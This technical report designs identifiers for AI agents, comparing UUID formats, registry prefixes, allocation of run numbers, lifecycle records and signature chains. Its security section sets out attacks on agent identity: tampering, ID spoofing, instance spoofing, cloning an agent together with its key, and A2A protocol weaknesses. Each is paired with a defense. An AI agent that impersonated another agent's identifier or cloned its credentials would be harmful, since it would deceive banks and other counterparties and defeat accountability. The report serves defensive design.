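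The estimate assumes that every draw is independent, and copied software can break that assumption. A computer's random number generator works from an internal state, so two machines with the same state produce the same numbers. Daytona starts its sandboxes quickly by resuming saved snapshots of configured machines, and Kahn reports that agents can also clone a running computer to try several approaches at once. If a clone keeps the old state, it may give its first new agent the same identifier that the original machine gives to its next one. Davis and colleagues warn developers to reset the generator with fresh randomness after such events, and add that an application spread over many machines relies on a trustworthy random source on every machine.

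How much a collision matters depends on the use. Davis and colleagues contrast a duplicate log entry, which slightly distorts statistics, with a duplicate key that sends an aircraft on the wrong course. For agents, a duplicate could lead a bank to block an innocent company's assistant when it meant to block a fraudster's. A prefix limits this damage because duplicates from one holder's faulty generator all fall within that holder's block and can't affect anybody else's agents.

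UUIDs once relied on the IEEE's registry for their uniqueness. Version 1 combines the time, a short counter and the MAC address of the computer that generates it. Since each MAC address was supposed to belong to a single piece of hardware, two computers could not produce the same UUID even at the same instant. Davis and colleagues now advise against putting MAC addresses in UUIDs, because an address reveals the machine's maker and helps attackers find the machine. Virtual machines have also made duplicate MAC addresses possible, so the addresses no longer guarantee unique UUIDs.

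### The prefix as a pointer to the holder

A bank that receives a version 4 UUID from an unknown agent can be nearly certain that no other agent was given the same number. But the bank can't tell whom to ask about the agent, because the number is random and contains no information about the company that generated it.

A central directory of every UUID would solve this, but for our one deployer it would have to accept 11,600 new entries a second, or 365 billion a year. Davis and colleagues advise against having computers check each new UUID with a central registry, because the traffic could slow everything down. With prefixes, the registry needs only one entry for each holder, and the bank can ask that holder about the suffix.

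The main reason to keep the IEEE's model of delegated blocks for agents is that people can use an agent's identifier to find the responsible company. Random numbers don't allow this, although they provide uniqueness almost as well, without fees or paperwork.

HOL's *Universal Agent ID Standard*, a draft for naming agents across different systems, puts the pointer in text after the identifier instead of in a prefix, for example as the name of a registry or an Internet domain. For agents that have no suitable identifier yet, the core of the name is a hash, a fixed-length code that a program computes from six facts about the agent: its registry, name, version, protocol, existing identifier and skills. Anyone can compute it without permission. But the same facts always give the same hash, so a thousand running copies with identical entries would share an identifier. A new version number would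 change the identifier even if the agent kept its memory and its owner. The hash can identify a configured agent, but a deployer would need to add something to tell one run from another.

### Four formats compared

A registry designer still has to decide how to fill in the suffix, and whether to use a prefix at all. Chan and colleagues leave this open. Their proposal allows an identifier to be random or to contain information such as the exact time the instance started.

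| Format | Length | Order when sorted | What a stranger can learn | How to find the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix and counter | Fixed, such as 128 bits | By holder, then by order of issue | The holder, and roughly how many numbers it has issued | Look up the prefix |
| Prefix and random suffix | Fixed, such as 128 bits | By holder only | The holder | Look up the prefix |
| Time-ordered UUID | 128 bits | By start time | The start time, to the millisecond | Needs a separate record |
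| Object identifier | Varies | Depends on each holder's numbering | Every organisation on the path | Follow the path down the tree |

A counter doesn't issue the same number twice, and it uses every number in the block. But a competitor who obtains one identifier on Monday and another on Friday can subtract them to estimate how many agents the company started that week. The identifiers are also easy to guess. A stranger who sees number 5,000 knows that 4,999 probably exists and can quote it in a false complaint.

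A random suffix avoids both problems but needs more bits. Suppose the registry uses 32 of a UUID's 122 free bits as a prefix and leaves 90 for a random suffix. A holder that issues a billion identifiers a day then has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of a collision in the first year and about a 42% chance within a century. That may be too high for payments. The holder can prevent collisions by checking each new suffix against its own records, which is much easier than checking against every holder's.

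Time-ordered UUIDs, known as version 7, exist mainly for databases. They begin with 48 bits for the time in milliseconds, followed by up to 74 random bits. A database keeps its index in order, so random identifiers go into scattered places, while time-ordered ones go in next to each other. Davis and colleagues put the speed difference at a factor of ten or more in some cases. The shorter random part hardly matters, since two version 7 UUIDs can collide only if they come from the same millisecond. If our deployer spread its billion daily starts evenly, the chance of any collision in a century would be about 1 in 90 million.

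All of these take little storage. A billion 128-bit identifiers take up 16 gigabytes in binary, or 36 gigabytes as text with dashes.

The fourth format, the object identifier, is a path through a tree of numbers. The holder of any branch can create further branches below it and hand them to others, so delegation can go to any depth. ITU (2019), a register kept by the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists who controls the top branches. Branch 0 belongs to the ITU's standards arm and branch 1 to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the two bodies run branch 2 jointly. Under branch 2, for example, number 16 is for registration within countries and number 40 is for the Universal Postal Union. Branch 2.25, added in 2003, is for UUIDs. Appending a UUID, written as a decimal number, gives a path such as 2.25.329800735698586629295641978511506172918.

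The tree never has to run out of numbers, because each branch can grow as large as necessary. It would suit a chain of companies in which a cloud provider passes part of its range to a software vendor, which passes part of that to a customer. However, the identifiers vary in length, and a long path exposes the whole chain to anyone who reads it. An investigator may also have to go through several organisations to reach the last one. Placing a UUID under the 2.25 branch makes it no easier to trace than any other UUID.

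### A possible 128-bit layout

The UUID standard allows a compromise in its version 8 format. This format leaves 122 bits for developers to use however they like, and Davis and colleagues recommend it for numbers that contain a code for the machine that generated them. They don't specify how different machines should get different codes, but a registry could use the same space for prefixes that it assigns.

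UUIDs have five groups of hexadecimal digits. One could divide them as follows:

1. The first group, eight digits long, is the prefix. Its 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion blocks.
2. The second group and the last three digits of the third are the durable agent's number. These 28 bits allow 268 million durable agents in each block.
3. The fourth and fifth groups are the run's number, with 62 bits after the two that the standard fixes.

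In 0000a7c3-0002-8f19-8000-00000000002a, the prefix is 0000a7c3, the durable agent is 0002f19 and the run is 2a, or 42 in decimal. The 8 at the start of the third group marks the version. A company with more than 268 million durable agents would need a second prefix, but there are plenty available.

The holder can choose a different method of assigning run numbers for each kind of agent. The importer's payments assistant might open ten sessions a day, and over a century its random 62-bit run numbers would have only about a 1 in 70 million chance of colliding. One-off chats with no memory all share a single reserved agent number, so a busy service could draw a billion run numbers a day from the same 62 bits. At that rate, random numbers would have an even chance of a collision within three days. For these chats the holder should use a counter, which would last more than 12 million years. The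 holder can disguise the order by scrambling the counter with a reversible code.

This layout has two weaknesses. Other developers use version 8 for other purposes, so a program can't tell from the number alone that its first eight digits are a registry prefix. The identifier would need a label in front of it. Davis and colleagues also advise against having programs interpret the parts of a UUID. Most programs could still follow that advice, since only someone looking up the holder needs to read the prefix.

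### The remaining uses of large, medium and small

In this layout every block is the same size. No holder is likely to fill one, so the registry doesn't need to sell different sizes to save numbers. Prefixes of equal length also make lookups simpler, since a program doesn't have to search for the longest match.

Block size would be a poor basis for fees, because recording a block of a trillion numbers costs the registry no more than recording a block of a thousand. The registry's main expenses are checking applicants and handling complaints, and it could charge for those. There is a precedent for setting fees by type of applicant, since Eastlake and colleagues note that the IEEE commonly waives them for standards organisations.

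Vetting is a better reason to have tiers. IANA sets a precedent by reviewing large requests more strictly, but it bases the threshold on the supply of numbers, so the threshold is 4,096 times as high for 64-bit numbers as for 48-bit ones. With agents, the risk depends more on what they can do than on how many there are. One agent with access to a company's bank account can cause more harm than a million agents that summarise news articles. A registry could have a basic tier for any identifiable applicant and a stricter tier for holders whose agents make payments or control equipment.

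The number of agents does matter when someone uses them to imitate a crowd. A ticket seller that allows four tickets per agent would lose its whole stock to a tout with 10,000 agents. If those agents share a prefix, the seller can limit tickets per prefix instead. The tout would then need many prefixes, so the registry should make it hard for one person to collect them, as the IEEE does by refusing separate blocks for each product or factory.

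A small block would not do the same job, because it caps the total number of agents that a new holder can start, not the rate. A careful firm that starts 100 agents a day would use up 4,096 numbers in six weeks, while a tout could do all the damage in one afternoon with the same block. The registry could instead require new holders to put the date in the suffix, followed by a 12-bit counter, so that each holder has at most 4,096 valid numbers for any one day. A holder could cheat by using leftover numbers from earlier dates, though a seller could refuse agents with old dates during a busy sale.

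Whatever tiers the registry chooses, it should store each holder's tier in the holder's record, not in the prefix. A firm that passes a stricter check can then move up a tier without renumbering its agents.

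## Issuing and retiring identifiers as agents come and go

A factory writes a MAC address to a network card once, and the card keeps that address until it is thrown away, perhaps ten years later. An agent may run for four seconds, start three sub-agents, stop, and resume a month later from saved messages. The holder of a block of agent identifiers therefore has to issue numbers continually, keep track of which ones are in use, and decide what to do with each one once it is no longer in use.

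*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent instance to a running program, which a computer's operating system identifies by a process ID. The operating system issues these IDs instantly and without asking anyone, and a deployer needs to issue agent identifiers the same way. But an operating system also reuses old process IDs for new programs. This does little harm, because nobody outside the computer will later ask what a particular process did. Reusing an agent's identifier could do more harm, because a bank may well ask a year later what that agent did.

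### From request to retirement

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. These let an operator withdraw an agent's permissions without deleting its record. *AgentHub* (2025), a design for a registry of agent software, stores such states in an append-only log, with a time and a reason for each entry. An investigator can then see that an agent was active on Tuesday even though its operator suspended it on Wednesday.

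The importer's payments assistant would go through these steps:

1. Request. The importer signs up, and the vendor notes who owns the agent, which tools it may use and whether it may start sub-agents.
2. Assignment. The vendor's software picks an unused number for the durable agent. Each time the importer opens a new session, the software also picks a run number.
3. Record. The software saves the number, the start time and the setup before the agent does anything outside the vendor's system. If it saved them later, a crash in between could leave the bank with a payment from a number that nobody can explain.
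4. Suspension. After a complaint, the vendor blocks the durable agent's number or a single run's number. It also needs a rule for unfinished work, such as a payment that is waiting for approval.
5. End. The session closes, and the software records the time and the reason. A crashed run can't report its own end, so another program has to look for runs that have gone silent.
6. Retirement. The importer cancels its subscription. The vendor retires the durable agent's number and keeps the record.

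*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for managing large groups of agents, requires a final report and a rule for unfinished work when an agent ends.

A reopened conversation keeps its run number, so the vendor has to treat a closed session as dormant and keep its number reserved. A change of tools starts a new run. *Authorization Architectures* would also have the vendor reapprove the assistant if it could now do more than the vendor originally agreed to, such as access email.

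An agent's owner can also change. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the Non-Human Identity Management Group recommends an owner of record for every identity issued to software. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), a proposal for tracking agents' actions, gives an agent a new number when its owner changes. The same rule would suit the importer's assistant if the importer sold its business, as long as the vendor linked the new number to the old one. Without that link, a sale would be an easy way to erase a bad record.

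### Assignment without a call to the registry

A central registry could number agents one at a time. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes a single operator that draws a random number for each agent that enrolls. It reserves these numbers for lasting, accountable agents rather than giving one to "every execution instance", which keeps the workload manageable. If 100 million people each enrolled one assistant over a year, the operator would issue about three numbers a second.

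Runs are far too frequent for the registry to issue an identifier for each one. Each agent would also have to wait for a reply before it could start, and no agent could start while the registry was down.

A deployer with a block can give each of its machines a share, and the machine can issue numbers from that share by counting up. In the 64-bit format, a large IEEE block leaves a 40-bit suffix for the deployer to assign. If the first 16 bits are a machine code and the other 24 are a counter, there are enough codes for 65,536 machines, and each machine can issue 16,777,216 numbers. Machine 500 is 01F4 in hexadecimal, so when its counter reaches 42 it issues the suffix 01:F4:00:00:2A. Adding one to a counter takes a few billionths of a second. No number is issued twice as long as every machine has a different code and never repeats a counter value.

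A fixed split wastes numbers, however. A deployer with only 1,000 machines uses 1.5% of the codes. If those machines together start a billion runs a day, each uses up its 16.8 million numbers in 17 days, although the whole block would have lasted three years at that rate.

The solution is to use the 16 bits to number chunks of identifiers instead of machines. The deployer runs a small program, the allocator, that gives each machine a chunk and records which machine has it. A machine requests another chunk when it has used half of its current one, so it never has to wait. At a billion runs a day, the allocator would hand out only about 60 chunks a day.

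### Crashes, snapshots and clocks

Suppose machine 500 saves its counter to disk once a minute. It crashes at 5,000, when the value on disk is 4,900, and after restarting it issues 4,901 to 5,000 a second time. To prevent this, the machine can save a limit in advance, such as 6,000, and save a higher one before going past it. After a crash it skips to 6,001. Each crash wastes up to 1,000 numbers, so a chunk would last through more than 16,000 crashes.

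Saving a limit doesn't prevent duplicates if the disk is restored to an earlier state. If an operator restores Monday's snapshot on Friday, the limit reverts to Monday's, and the machine reissues the numbers it has issued since. It can't detect the mistake from its own records, because they have reverted too. Cloning a machine causes the same problem immediately, since the original and the clone both count up from the same point in the same chunk.

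A machine should therefore get a new chunk every time it starts, resumes from a snapshot or is created as a clone. With 16 bits for the chunk, a deployer that made 10,000 such starts a day would run out of chunks within a week. Dividing the 62-bit run numbers in the 128-bit layout into 32 bits for the chunk and 30 for the counter would provide 4.3 billion chunks of about a billion numbers each, enough to last the same deployer more than a thousand years.

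The allocator may also need to be restored from a snapshot. When this happens to the central registry, Drake requires the operator to use the registrars' copies to account for every change it has confirmed since the snapshot before it accepts new ones. A deployer can simply skip past the chunks in use. If its allocator hands out 60 chunks a day and the snapshot is a week old, it can skip the next 1,000 and be sure that it has passed them all.

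Clocks matter only when numbers contain a date or time, such as the dated suffixes a registry might require new holders to use. If a machine's clock goes back from 5 December to 4 December and its counter restarts at zero, the machine issues the previous day's numbers again. Its software should store the latest date it has used and never issue a number with an earlier one.

A duplicate address on an office network gets noticed because connections drop, but two agents with the same number both work normally, and the duplicate shows up only in the records. For example, the deployer's log may contain two start times for one run, or actions dated after the run ended. The log database is the best place to catch this, since it can raise an alarm when a second start record arrives for an existing number. The deployer can then stop using the chunk and tell the two runs apart by machine and start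 time, but it can't take the number back from a bank that has already stored it.

### How virtual machines got their addresses

Data centers ran into these problems with virtual machines long before they had AI agents. A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a complete computer, and software called a hypervisor runs many of them on one physical host. Each virtual machine needs a MAC address, but no manufacturer assigns it one.

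VMware, a hypervisor maker, divides its own IEEE prefix, 00:50:56, among management servers. The fourth octet is 128 plus the server's ID, and the last two are random, so server 5 issues addresses that begin 00:50:56:85. This allows 64 servers with up to 64,000 addresses each, which VMware considers suitable for small deployments. A host disconnected from its server generates addresses under a separate prefix, 00:0C:29, to avoid conflicts.

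The division works only if no two servers on a network have the same ID, as Broadcom's *Virtual machine MAC address conflicts or has a duplicate MAC address* warns customers. If two servers shared an ID and each ran 1,000 virtual machines, about 15 addresses would appear twice on average. The warning may be out of date. According to *Is the vCenter Server Unique ID Still Important Today?* (2022), VMware's engineers said that settings introduced almost a decade earlier had removed the need for unique IDs.

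Microsoft derives the part of a virtual machine's MAC address that identifies the host from the host's IP address. Microsoft's *Hyper-V*, a guide to the company's hypervisor, shows a host whose MAC addresses begin with Microsoft's prefix, 00-15-5D, followed by C8-6A, the last two octets of its IP address in hexadecimal. The one remaining octet allows 256 addresses. If two hosts in different parts of a company have IP addresses with the same last two octets, they get the same 256 MAC addresses. Microsoft's *Windows Hyper-V server has a default limit of 256 dynamic MAC addresses* explains that when a host runs out, the next virtual machine fails to start, with an "invalid address" error that gives little hint of a shortage.

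Duplicate addresses also arise when virtual machines are moved, suspended or copied. A reader's comment on *How to Set Dynamic MAC Address On a Hyper-V VM with PowerShell* describes a machine that kept its address when it moved to a second host, while the first host treated that address as free. *MAC Address Assignment from vCenter* (2014), a blog's copy of VMware's instructions, covers the case of a suspended machine that resumes after the server has assigned its address to another machine. On Vladan's virtualization blog, one reader names cloned host installations as the most common cause of duplicates, and another says that test restores from backups often trigger the duplicate-address alarm. These are anecdotes, but anyone deploying agents should expect all of these cases, because agents are also moved, suspended and started from copies.

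In both companies' schemes, each machine's code comes from a setting or an IP address that nobody was required to keep unique. An allocator that assigns codes and records them avoids that weakness.

### Local addresses and assignment by protocol

Administrators can also number virtual machines with local addresses, which must be unique only on one network. VMware says these offer 2^46 possibilities, compared with about 16 million under one universal prefix. An administrator might choose the prefix 02:12:34 and give each management server its own fourth octet, which VMware says allows 255 servers with about 65,000 addresses each.

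If every administrator invents a separate scheme, two schemes may clash when their networks join. In 2017 the IEEE published an optional plan that uses two more bits of the first octet to divide local addresses into four quadrants. For an address that belongs to a single interface, the second hexadecimal digit shows the quadrant.

| Second digit | Quadrant | Who assigns the addresses |
|---|---|---|
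| 2 | Administratively assigned | The network's administrator, by any method |
| A | Extended local | The holder of a Company ID, which forms the first 24 bits |
| E | Standard assigned | A protocol that an IEEE 802 standard defines |
| 6 | Reserved | Nobody yet, though an administrator can use it at some risk of later conflicts |

Eastlake and colleagues note that there is no automated way to check whether networks follow the plan, so it is hard to say how many do. The IEEE intended a protocol called 802.1CQ to let devices claim addresses in the "standard assigned" quadrant among themselves or get them from a server. It approved the project in 2016, and IEEE 802.1's *P802.1CQ* lists drafts up to July 2022. In January 2025 IEEE 802.1 announced that the project's authorisation had expired before the standard was complete.

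The Internet's standards body did finish a protocol for leasing blocks of MAC addresses. *Link-Layer Address Assignment Mechanism for DHCPv6* (Volz, Mrugalski and Bernardos, 2020) adds this function to DHCP, which networks use to lease IP addresses to computers. A hypervisor might request 1,000 addresses. The server offers a block, which may be smaller, and confirms it once the hypervisor accepts. The hypervisor can then assign those addresses to its virtual machines without another request.

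The lease has an end date unless the administrator makes it permanent. Under the recommended settings, the hypervisor tries to renew after half the term and, if that fails, tries any available server after 80%. The hypervisor can't enlarge a block, so it requests another when it needs more addresses. It can return a block only as a whole. This keeps the server's records short, but one long-lived virtual machine can stop the hypervisor from returning any of the block.

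The protocol doesn't seem to have caught on. It had no implementations when it was approved, according to IESG's *Protocol Action* (2020). Kea, a DHCP server made by Mrugalski's employer, doesn't include it in the list of supported standards in *The DHCPv6 Server*. Most virtual machines probably still get addresses by the hypervisor makers' own methods, which are on by default. Leasing blocks is still a good model for a deployer's allocator, except that the deployer shouldn't take numbers back and reissue them.

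### Why old numbers should not return

Volz and colleagues allow a hypervisor to give a deleted machine's address to a new one. This is reasonable for a MAC address, because switches drop old entries within minutes. People keep an agent's number in their records for much longer. Suppose the importer's assistant pays a fraudster in January, and the bank blocks its number. The importer cancels the service, and in June the vendor gives the number to a florist's assistant. The bank then refuses the florist's payments. Anyone who searches the bank's logs for the number finds two businesses' payments mixed together, and a lookup at the vendor wrongly returns the florist as the sender of the January payment.

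Before reusing a number, the vendor would have to wait until everyone had deleted it from their logs and block lists, and it can't know when that is. Suppose it waits seven years to be safe. At a billion runs a day, 2.6 trillion retired numbers would be unavailable at any time, which requires a 42-bit suffix. A 46-bit suffix would let the vendor go a century without reusing any. Reuse would therefore save four bits per identifier but create a permanent risk of confusion. With a 40-bit suffix, the vendor could wait no more than three years before reusing a number, so a deployer of that size should get another block.

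An issuer whose pool is too small for this can at least delay reuse. According to Microsoft's *How does a NIC inside a VM get a MAC address assigned?*, a Hyper-V host assigns its 256 addresses in rotation. If the host created ten virtual machines a day, a freed address would stay out of use for up to 26 days.

Drake and Hood both rule out reusing agent identifiers. Drake rejects domain names as permanent identifiers because they expire and pass to new owners. In Hood's design, an agent keeps its number even after its permission is revoked.

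### The cost of keeping records

A number can stay retired even if the deployer deletes everything else about the agent. A deployer that assigns numbers with a counter only has to store the highest value issued in each chunk, while one that uses random suffixes needs the full list of old numbers if it wants to check new ones against them.

A retired number is of little use to an investigator who can't look up what it referred to. A basic record for a run might take 200 bytes. The run's own number and its parent's take 16 bytes each, the start and end times take 16 together, and a code that identifies the setup takes 32. The other 120 bytes can hold the owner's account, the machine, the reason the run ended and a digital signature.

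A billion of these records a day come to 200 gigabytes, or 73 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing one year's records costs $1,460 a month, and storing ten years' records costs $14,600. Backup copies and a searchable index might triple that, which would still be a small expense for a company that runs a billion agents a day.

Transcripts cost far more to store. If the average run produces 100 kilobytes of text, a year's transcripts take up 36.5 petabytes, 500 times as much as the basic records, and cost $730,000 a month at the same price. In their earlier paper, Chan and colleagues accept that storage may limit how long information about an instance stays available, and suggest that the period could depend on what the agent does. A deployer could keep basic records permanently, transcripts of payments for as long as the bank keeps its own records, and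 transcripts of casual chats for a few weeks.

Permanent records need a fixed size, or someone will fill them with excess data. Drake's registry accepts only items such as numbers, dates and keys. It excludes free text and web links, and limits how fast anyone can add records. Privacy law may require a deployer to remove a person's details. Hood suggests blanking those fields and keeping the rest of the entry, so the identifier still leads to a record.

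### Numbers for sub-agents

The deployer's software should issue each sub-agent's number, because an agent that chose the number itself could assign one belonging to another customer, either by mistake or because an attacker had hijacked the agent. When an agent requests a sub-agent, the software checks that the agent is allowed to have one, issues a run number from the machine's chunk, and records the agent as the parent. *Authorization Architectures* includes the right to create sub-agents among the details to settle at registration, and calls for a fresh review when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent.

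Sub-agents may also run at another company. Chan and colleagues imagine a scammer whose agent starts sub-agents at several deployers to make phone calls. Each deployer has to number its sub-agent from its own block, since it can't know which numbers are free in anyone else's. It should also ask for the parent agent's number and store it. The parent's deployer should store the sub-agent's number too, so that a search can start from either agent. But if the scammer opens an account with each deployer by hand, there is no parent number to pass on.

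If each agent's record identifies its parent, the numbers can be in any order and the family tree can have any shape, so the identifier's length doesn't limit the depth of delegation. If the number itself encoded the tree, as an object identifier does with its branches, and used eight bits for each generation, the 62-bit run number would have room for only seven generations. No agent could have more than 256 children, far too few for a job with 10,000 agents.

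Deployers still need a limit, because sub-agents multiply quickly. If every agent starts ten others, there are 1,111 agents after three generations and more than 1.1 million after six. A cap on depth is too crude, because it would stop a harmless chain in which each agent hands over to one successor, yet allow a single agent to start 10,000 helpers directly. A better method is to give the first agent a budget of, say, 1,000 descendants. When it starts a helper that needs its own helpers, it passes on part of the budget, much as a block holder passes on part of a block.

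Suspending an agent has to stop its sub-agents too. *The Agent Operating System* requires that revoking an agent's authority stop any new work by the agents it has delegated to. This is simple within one deployer, because sub-agents that exist only for a task share the durable agent's number, and blocking that number blocks them all. Sub-agents at other companies have different prefixes, so the first deployer has to notify each company, using its stored list of sub-agents.

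### Events for the registry and events for the deployer

The registry needs to see events that change who answers for a block. Everything that happens to individual agents within the block is for the deployer to record. For a deployer with a billion runs a day, the division would look like this:

| Event | Frequency | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| The registry assigns, suspends or withdraws a block | A few times in the deployer's lifetime | Registry |
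| The deployer changes its name, owner or contact details, or closes | Every few years | Registry, after a report from the deployer |
| A durable agent starts, changes owner, or enters suspension or retirement | Perhaps thousands a day | Deployer |
| A machine takes a new chunk | At least 60 a day | Deployer |
| A run starts, goes dormant, resumes or ends | Billions a day | Deployer |
| An agent starts a sub-agent at another company | Varies | Both deployers |

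The third row is open to dispute. A bank would want to know when a vendor suspends an assistant, and it may not trust the vendor to report this promptly. Hood would put such changes in a shared public log and leave the records of individual actions with the agents' operators. If 100 million assistants each changed state once a month, the log would receive about 38 entries a second, which is feasible. A registry could start by requiring these entries only from holders in its stricter tier, whose agents make payments or control equipment.

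If a deployer closes, the registry should permanently retire its prefix, because a new holder would inherit complaints about the old one. Someone else also needs to keep the deployer's records. Drake requires the central registry to deposit protected copies of its data so that a successor could take over without renumbering anyone, and a registry of blocks could ask its holders to do the same. With those copies, if the payments vendor went bankrupt in March, the bank could still find out in April who owned the assistant that paid the fraudster.

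## Proving that an agent is the one its identifier names

The vendor's records lead the bank to the right assistant only if that assistant sent the payment request. Anyone who has seen the importer's number in an email or a log can put it on their own request.

Like a MAC address, an agent's identifier does not by itself prove who is using it. Software on a device fills in the sender's MAC address on every frame, and on most laptops the owner can change it with one command. The IEEE's public list offers no way to check whether a device is entitled to the address it uses. If an office network admits only devices whose MAC addresses are on a list, a visitor can connect by copying the address of a listed printer.

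Someone who copies a printer's MAC address can use it only on the printer's own network, so they have to be nearby. An agent's identifier works across the Internet, and it may come with permission to spend money.

### Tampering and spoofing

Chan and colleagues use the term "ID" for an identifier together with information about the agent, such as its deployer's name or a link to its past incidents. They describe three attacks, and the importer could suffer any of them:

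- **Tampering.** An attacker changes a genuine ID on its way to the recipient. Someone who controls a server between the assistant and the bank could replace the link to the assistant's incident record with a link to an empty one.
- **ID spoofing.** An attacker makes up an ID and claims that a trusted company issued it. A fraudster's agent could pick an unused number under the payments vendor's prefix.
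- **Instance spoofing.** An attacker uses a genuine ID for a different agent. The fraudster's agent could present the importer's own number, copied from an old payment notice.

Chan and colleagues suggest countering each attack with an existing technology. TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, protects an ID in transit. Whoever creates an ID can sign it digitally. Standards that record where content came from, such as C2PA, can tie an ID to a particular agent's output.

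None of this guarantees that the information in an ID is true, since even an honest deployer can link to the wrong document. Chan and colleagues also warn about relying on IDs that nobody can verify. An innocent user could be accused and lack the expertise to point out the system's flaw, so investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Agents from different companies already work together on weak evidence of each other's identity. Many use Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, in which each agent publishes a card describing itself and its skills. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the protocol's specification and found 11 vulnerabilities that remain even if everyone follows the rules and turns on every optional protection. Signing the card is optional, and nobody has to verify the skills it lists. Identity checks also cover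 only one step at a time, so if the importer's assistant passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the third can check who the second is but not who started the task.

### Signatures that follow the prefix

A registry of blocks can do better, because whoever assigns a block or an identifier can also issue proof of who holds it. The proof relies on pairs of keys. The owner of a pair signs data with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party.

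Suppose the vendor holds the prefix 0000a7c3. A payment would go as follows:

1. The registry publishes its own public key, and the bank installs it once.
2. The registry signs a certificate for the vendor. It contains the prefix 0000a7c3, the vendor's public key and an expiry date, perhaps a year away.
3. The importer opens a session. The vendor's software creates a key pair for the run and signs a credential that contains the full identifier, 0000a7c3-0002-8f19-8000-00000000002a, the run's public key and an expiry time one hour away.
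4. The assistant asks the bank to make a payment. The bank replies with a random number that it has never used before.
5. The assistant's software signs the random number together with the payment details. It sends the bank this signature, the credential and the vendor's certificate.
6. The bank checks the registry's signature on the certificate, the vendor's signature on the credential and the run's signature on the payment. It also checks the expiry times and makes sure that the identifier starts with the prefix in the certificate.

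If someone alters the credential, the vendor's signature no longer matches. A made-up identifier has no valid signature, and a copied credential is useless without the run's private key. The random number stops an attacker from resending a recorded payment request.

The bank doesn't have to contact the registry or the vendor during any of this. The vendor can sign the credentials for a billion runs a day, plus renewals, on one modern processor core with a fast signature method.

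The prefix check in the last step keeps each holder within its own block. Without it, a dishonest company with the prefix 0000b210 could sign a credential for the importer's assistant, and the bank would accept it because the registry had certified the company's key. Network operators already use similar certificates for IP addresses. In a system called RPKI, each certificate lists blocks of addresses, and software rejects any certificate for addresses that its issuer doesn't hold. The check protects only the relying parties whose software performs it, so a bank that skips it is exposed to every dishonest holder.

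The vendor can add a link to the chain by keeping its main key offline and giving each server a certificate that covers only the server's current chunk of run numbers. An attacker who breaks into one server could still impersonate any of the vendor's durable agents, but all the false run numbers would come from that chunk. The vendor could then disown the chunk while its other servers kept working.

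Short-lived credentials make it easy to suspend an agent, because the vendor can stop renewing them. But if the vendor signs a one-hour credential at 10:00 and suspends the agent at 10:05, the agent can keep making payments for another 55 minutes. A bank could require five-minute credentials for payments or check each large payment with the vendor. The vendor's own certificate lasts much longer, so the registry has to publish a list of certificates it has withdrawn. The list would stay short because each holder would have only one certificate.

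*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) proposes a chain with less delegation. Registrars help companies prepare their agents' identities, but a central root has to accept every version of every agent before others can find it. This gives the root more control than a registry of blocks would have, but also far more work.

### Workload identity in data centers

Many companies already use short-lived credentials inside their own data centers. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying the workloads that run there, which are programs that each do one job, such as calculating postage for an online shop. It is a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software for data centers, and its reference implementation is SPIRE.

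A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, for example spiffe://vendor.example/payments. The first part names the trust domain, which is the set of systems that one organisation manages under common rules. The organisation assigns the rest, so the trust domain name serves as a prefix.

Before SPIRE issues a credential, it inspects the program, or workload, requesting it. This step is called attestation. Palo Alto Networks lists the account the program runs under and a hash of its file among the things checked. According to SPIFFE, the workload then receives its identifier, a private key, a short-lived certificate and the public keys it needs to check other workloads. SecureW2's *Workload Identity* notes that by default the certificate lasts one hour, and an alternative credential, a signed token, lasts five minutes. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that these lifetimes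 are short because anyone who steals a workload's key can impersonate the workload until the key expires.

SPIFFE has no worldwide registry. Each organisation signs the identities in its own trust domain, so the bank would need a reliable way to get the vendor's public keys before it could check any of the vendor's agents.

The WIMSE working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is writing standards for workloads that interact across such boundaries. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) requires a secure way to match a trust domain to its keys but does not specify the method. One method would be for a registry to sign a certificate for each prefix.

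Their draft also allows an identifier to refer to a workload, a service or a single running instance, depending on the issuer's policy. The bank would have to learn each vendor's policy before it knew whether blocking an identifier would stop one session or a whole product. A registry could avoid this by fixing what each part of the number means, as the division into durable agents and runs does.

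WIMSE is well behind SPIFFE. In June 2026, IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven drafts from the group and no finished standard. Only one, on current practices, had the group's consensus and was waiting for its write-up. Other engineers had submitted related drafts, including one on applying WIMSE to AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) also proposes using WIMSE and OAuth for agents instead of inventing new protocols. A registry would be wise to reuse these credential formats too, since banks and cloud companies may support them anyway.

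### Copying an agent together with its key

An attacker who copies the memory and disk of the server that runs the importer's assistant also gets the run's private key. A clone of the assistant can then answer the bank's random number as well as the original can, so the bank accepts both even though it performs every check correctly.

The same thing can happen by accident when an operator starts several servers from one saved state.

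Short-lived credentials limit how long a clone can operate. If the vendor signed a one-hour credential at 9:00 and the attacker copied the server at 9:10, the clone has 50 minutes before it must renew. The vendor can require a new key at each renewal and accept only one renewal from each old key. If the original renews at 9:50 and the clone tries to renew with the old key at 9:55, the vendor knows there are two copies. It can't be sure which is the original, because the clone could have renewed first, so it should stop both and start a new run from a state it trusts. This check won't catch a clone that needs only one fraudulent payment, because that clone will never try to renew.

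A better defense is to keep the key where the agent can't reach it. *InterSAGE*, a proposed set of security protocols for agents by Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), gives a separate trusted program control of each agent's private key. The agent can request signatures from this program but never has access to the key. The program can store the key in a protected file, in the operating system's keychain or in a secure area of the processor. An attacker who clones a whole virtual machine also copies any key stored in an ordinary file, but not one held inside the hardware.

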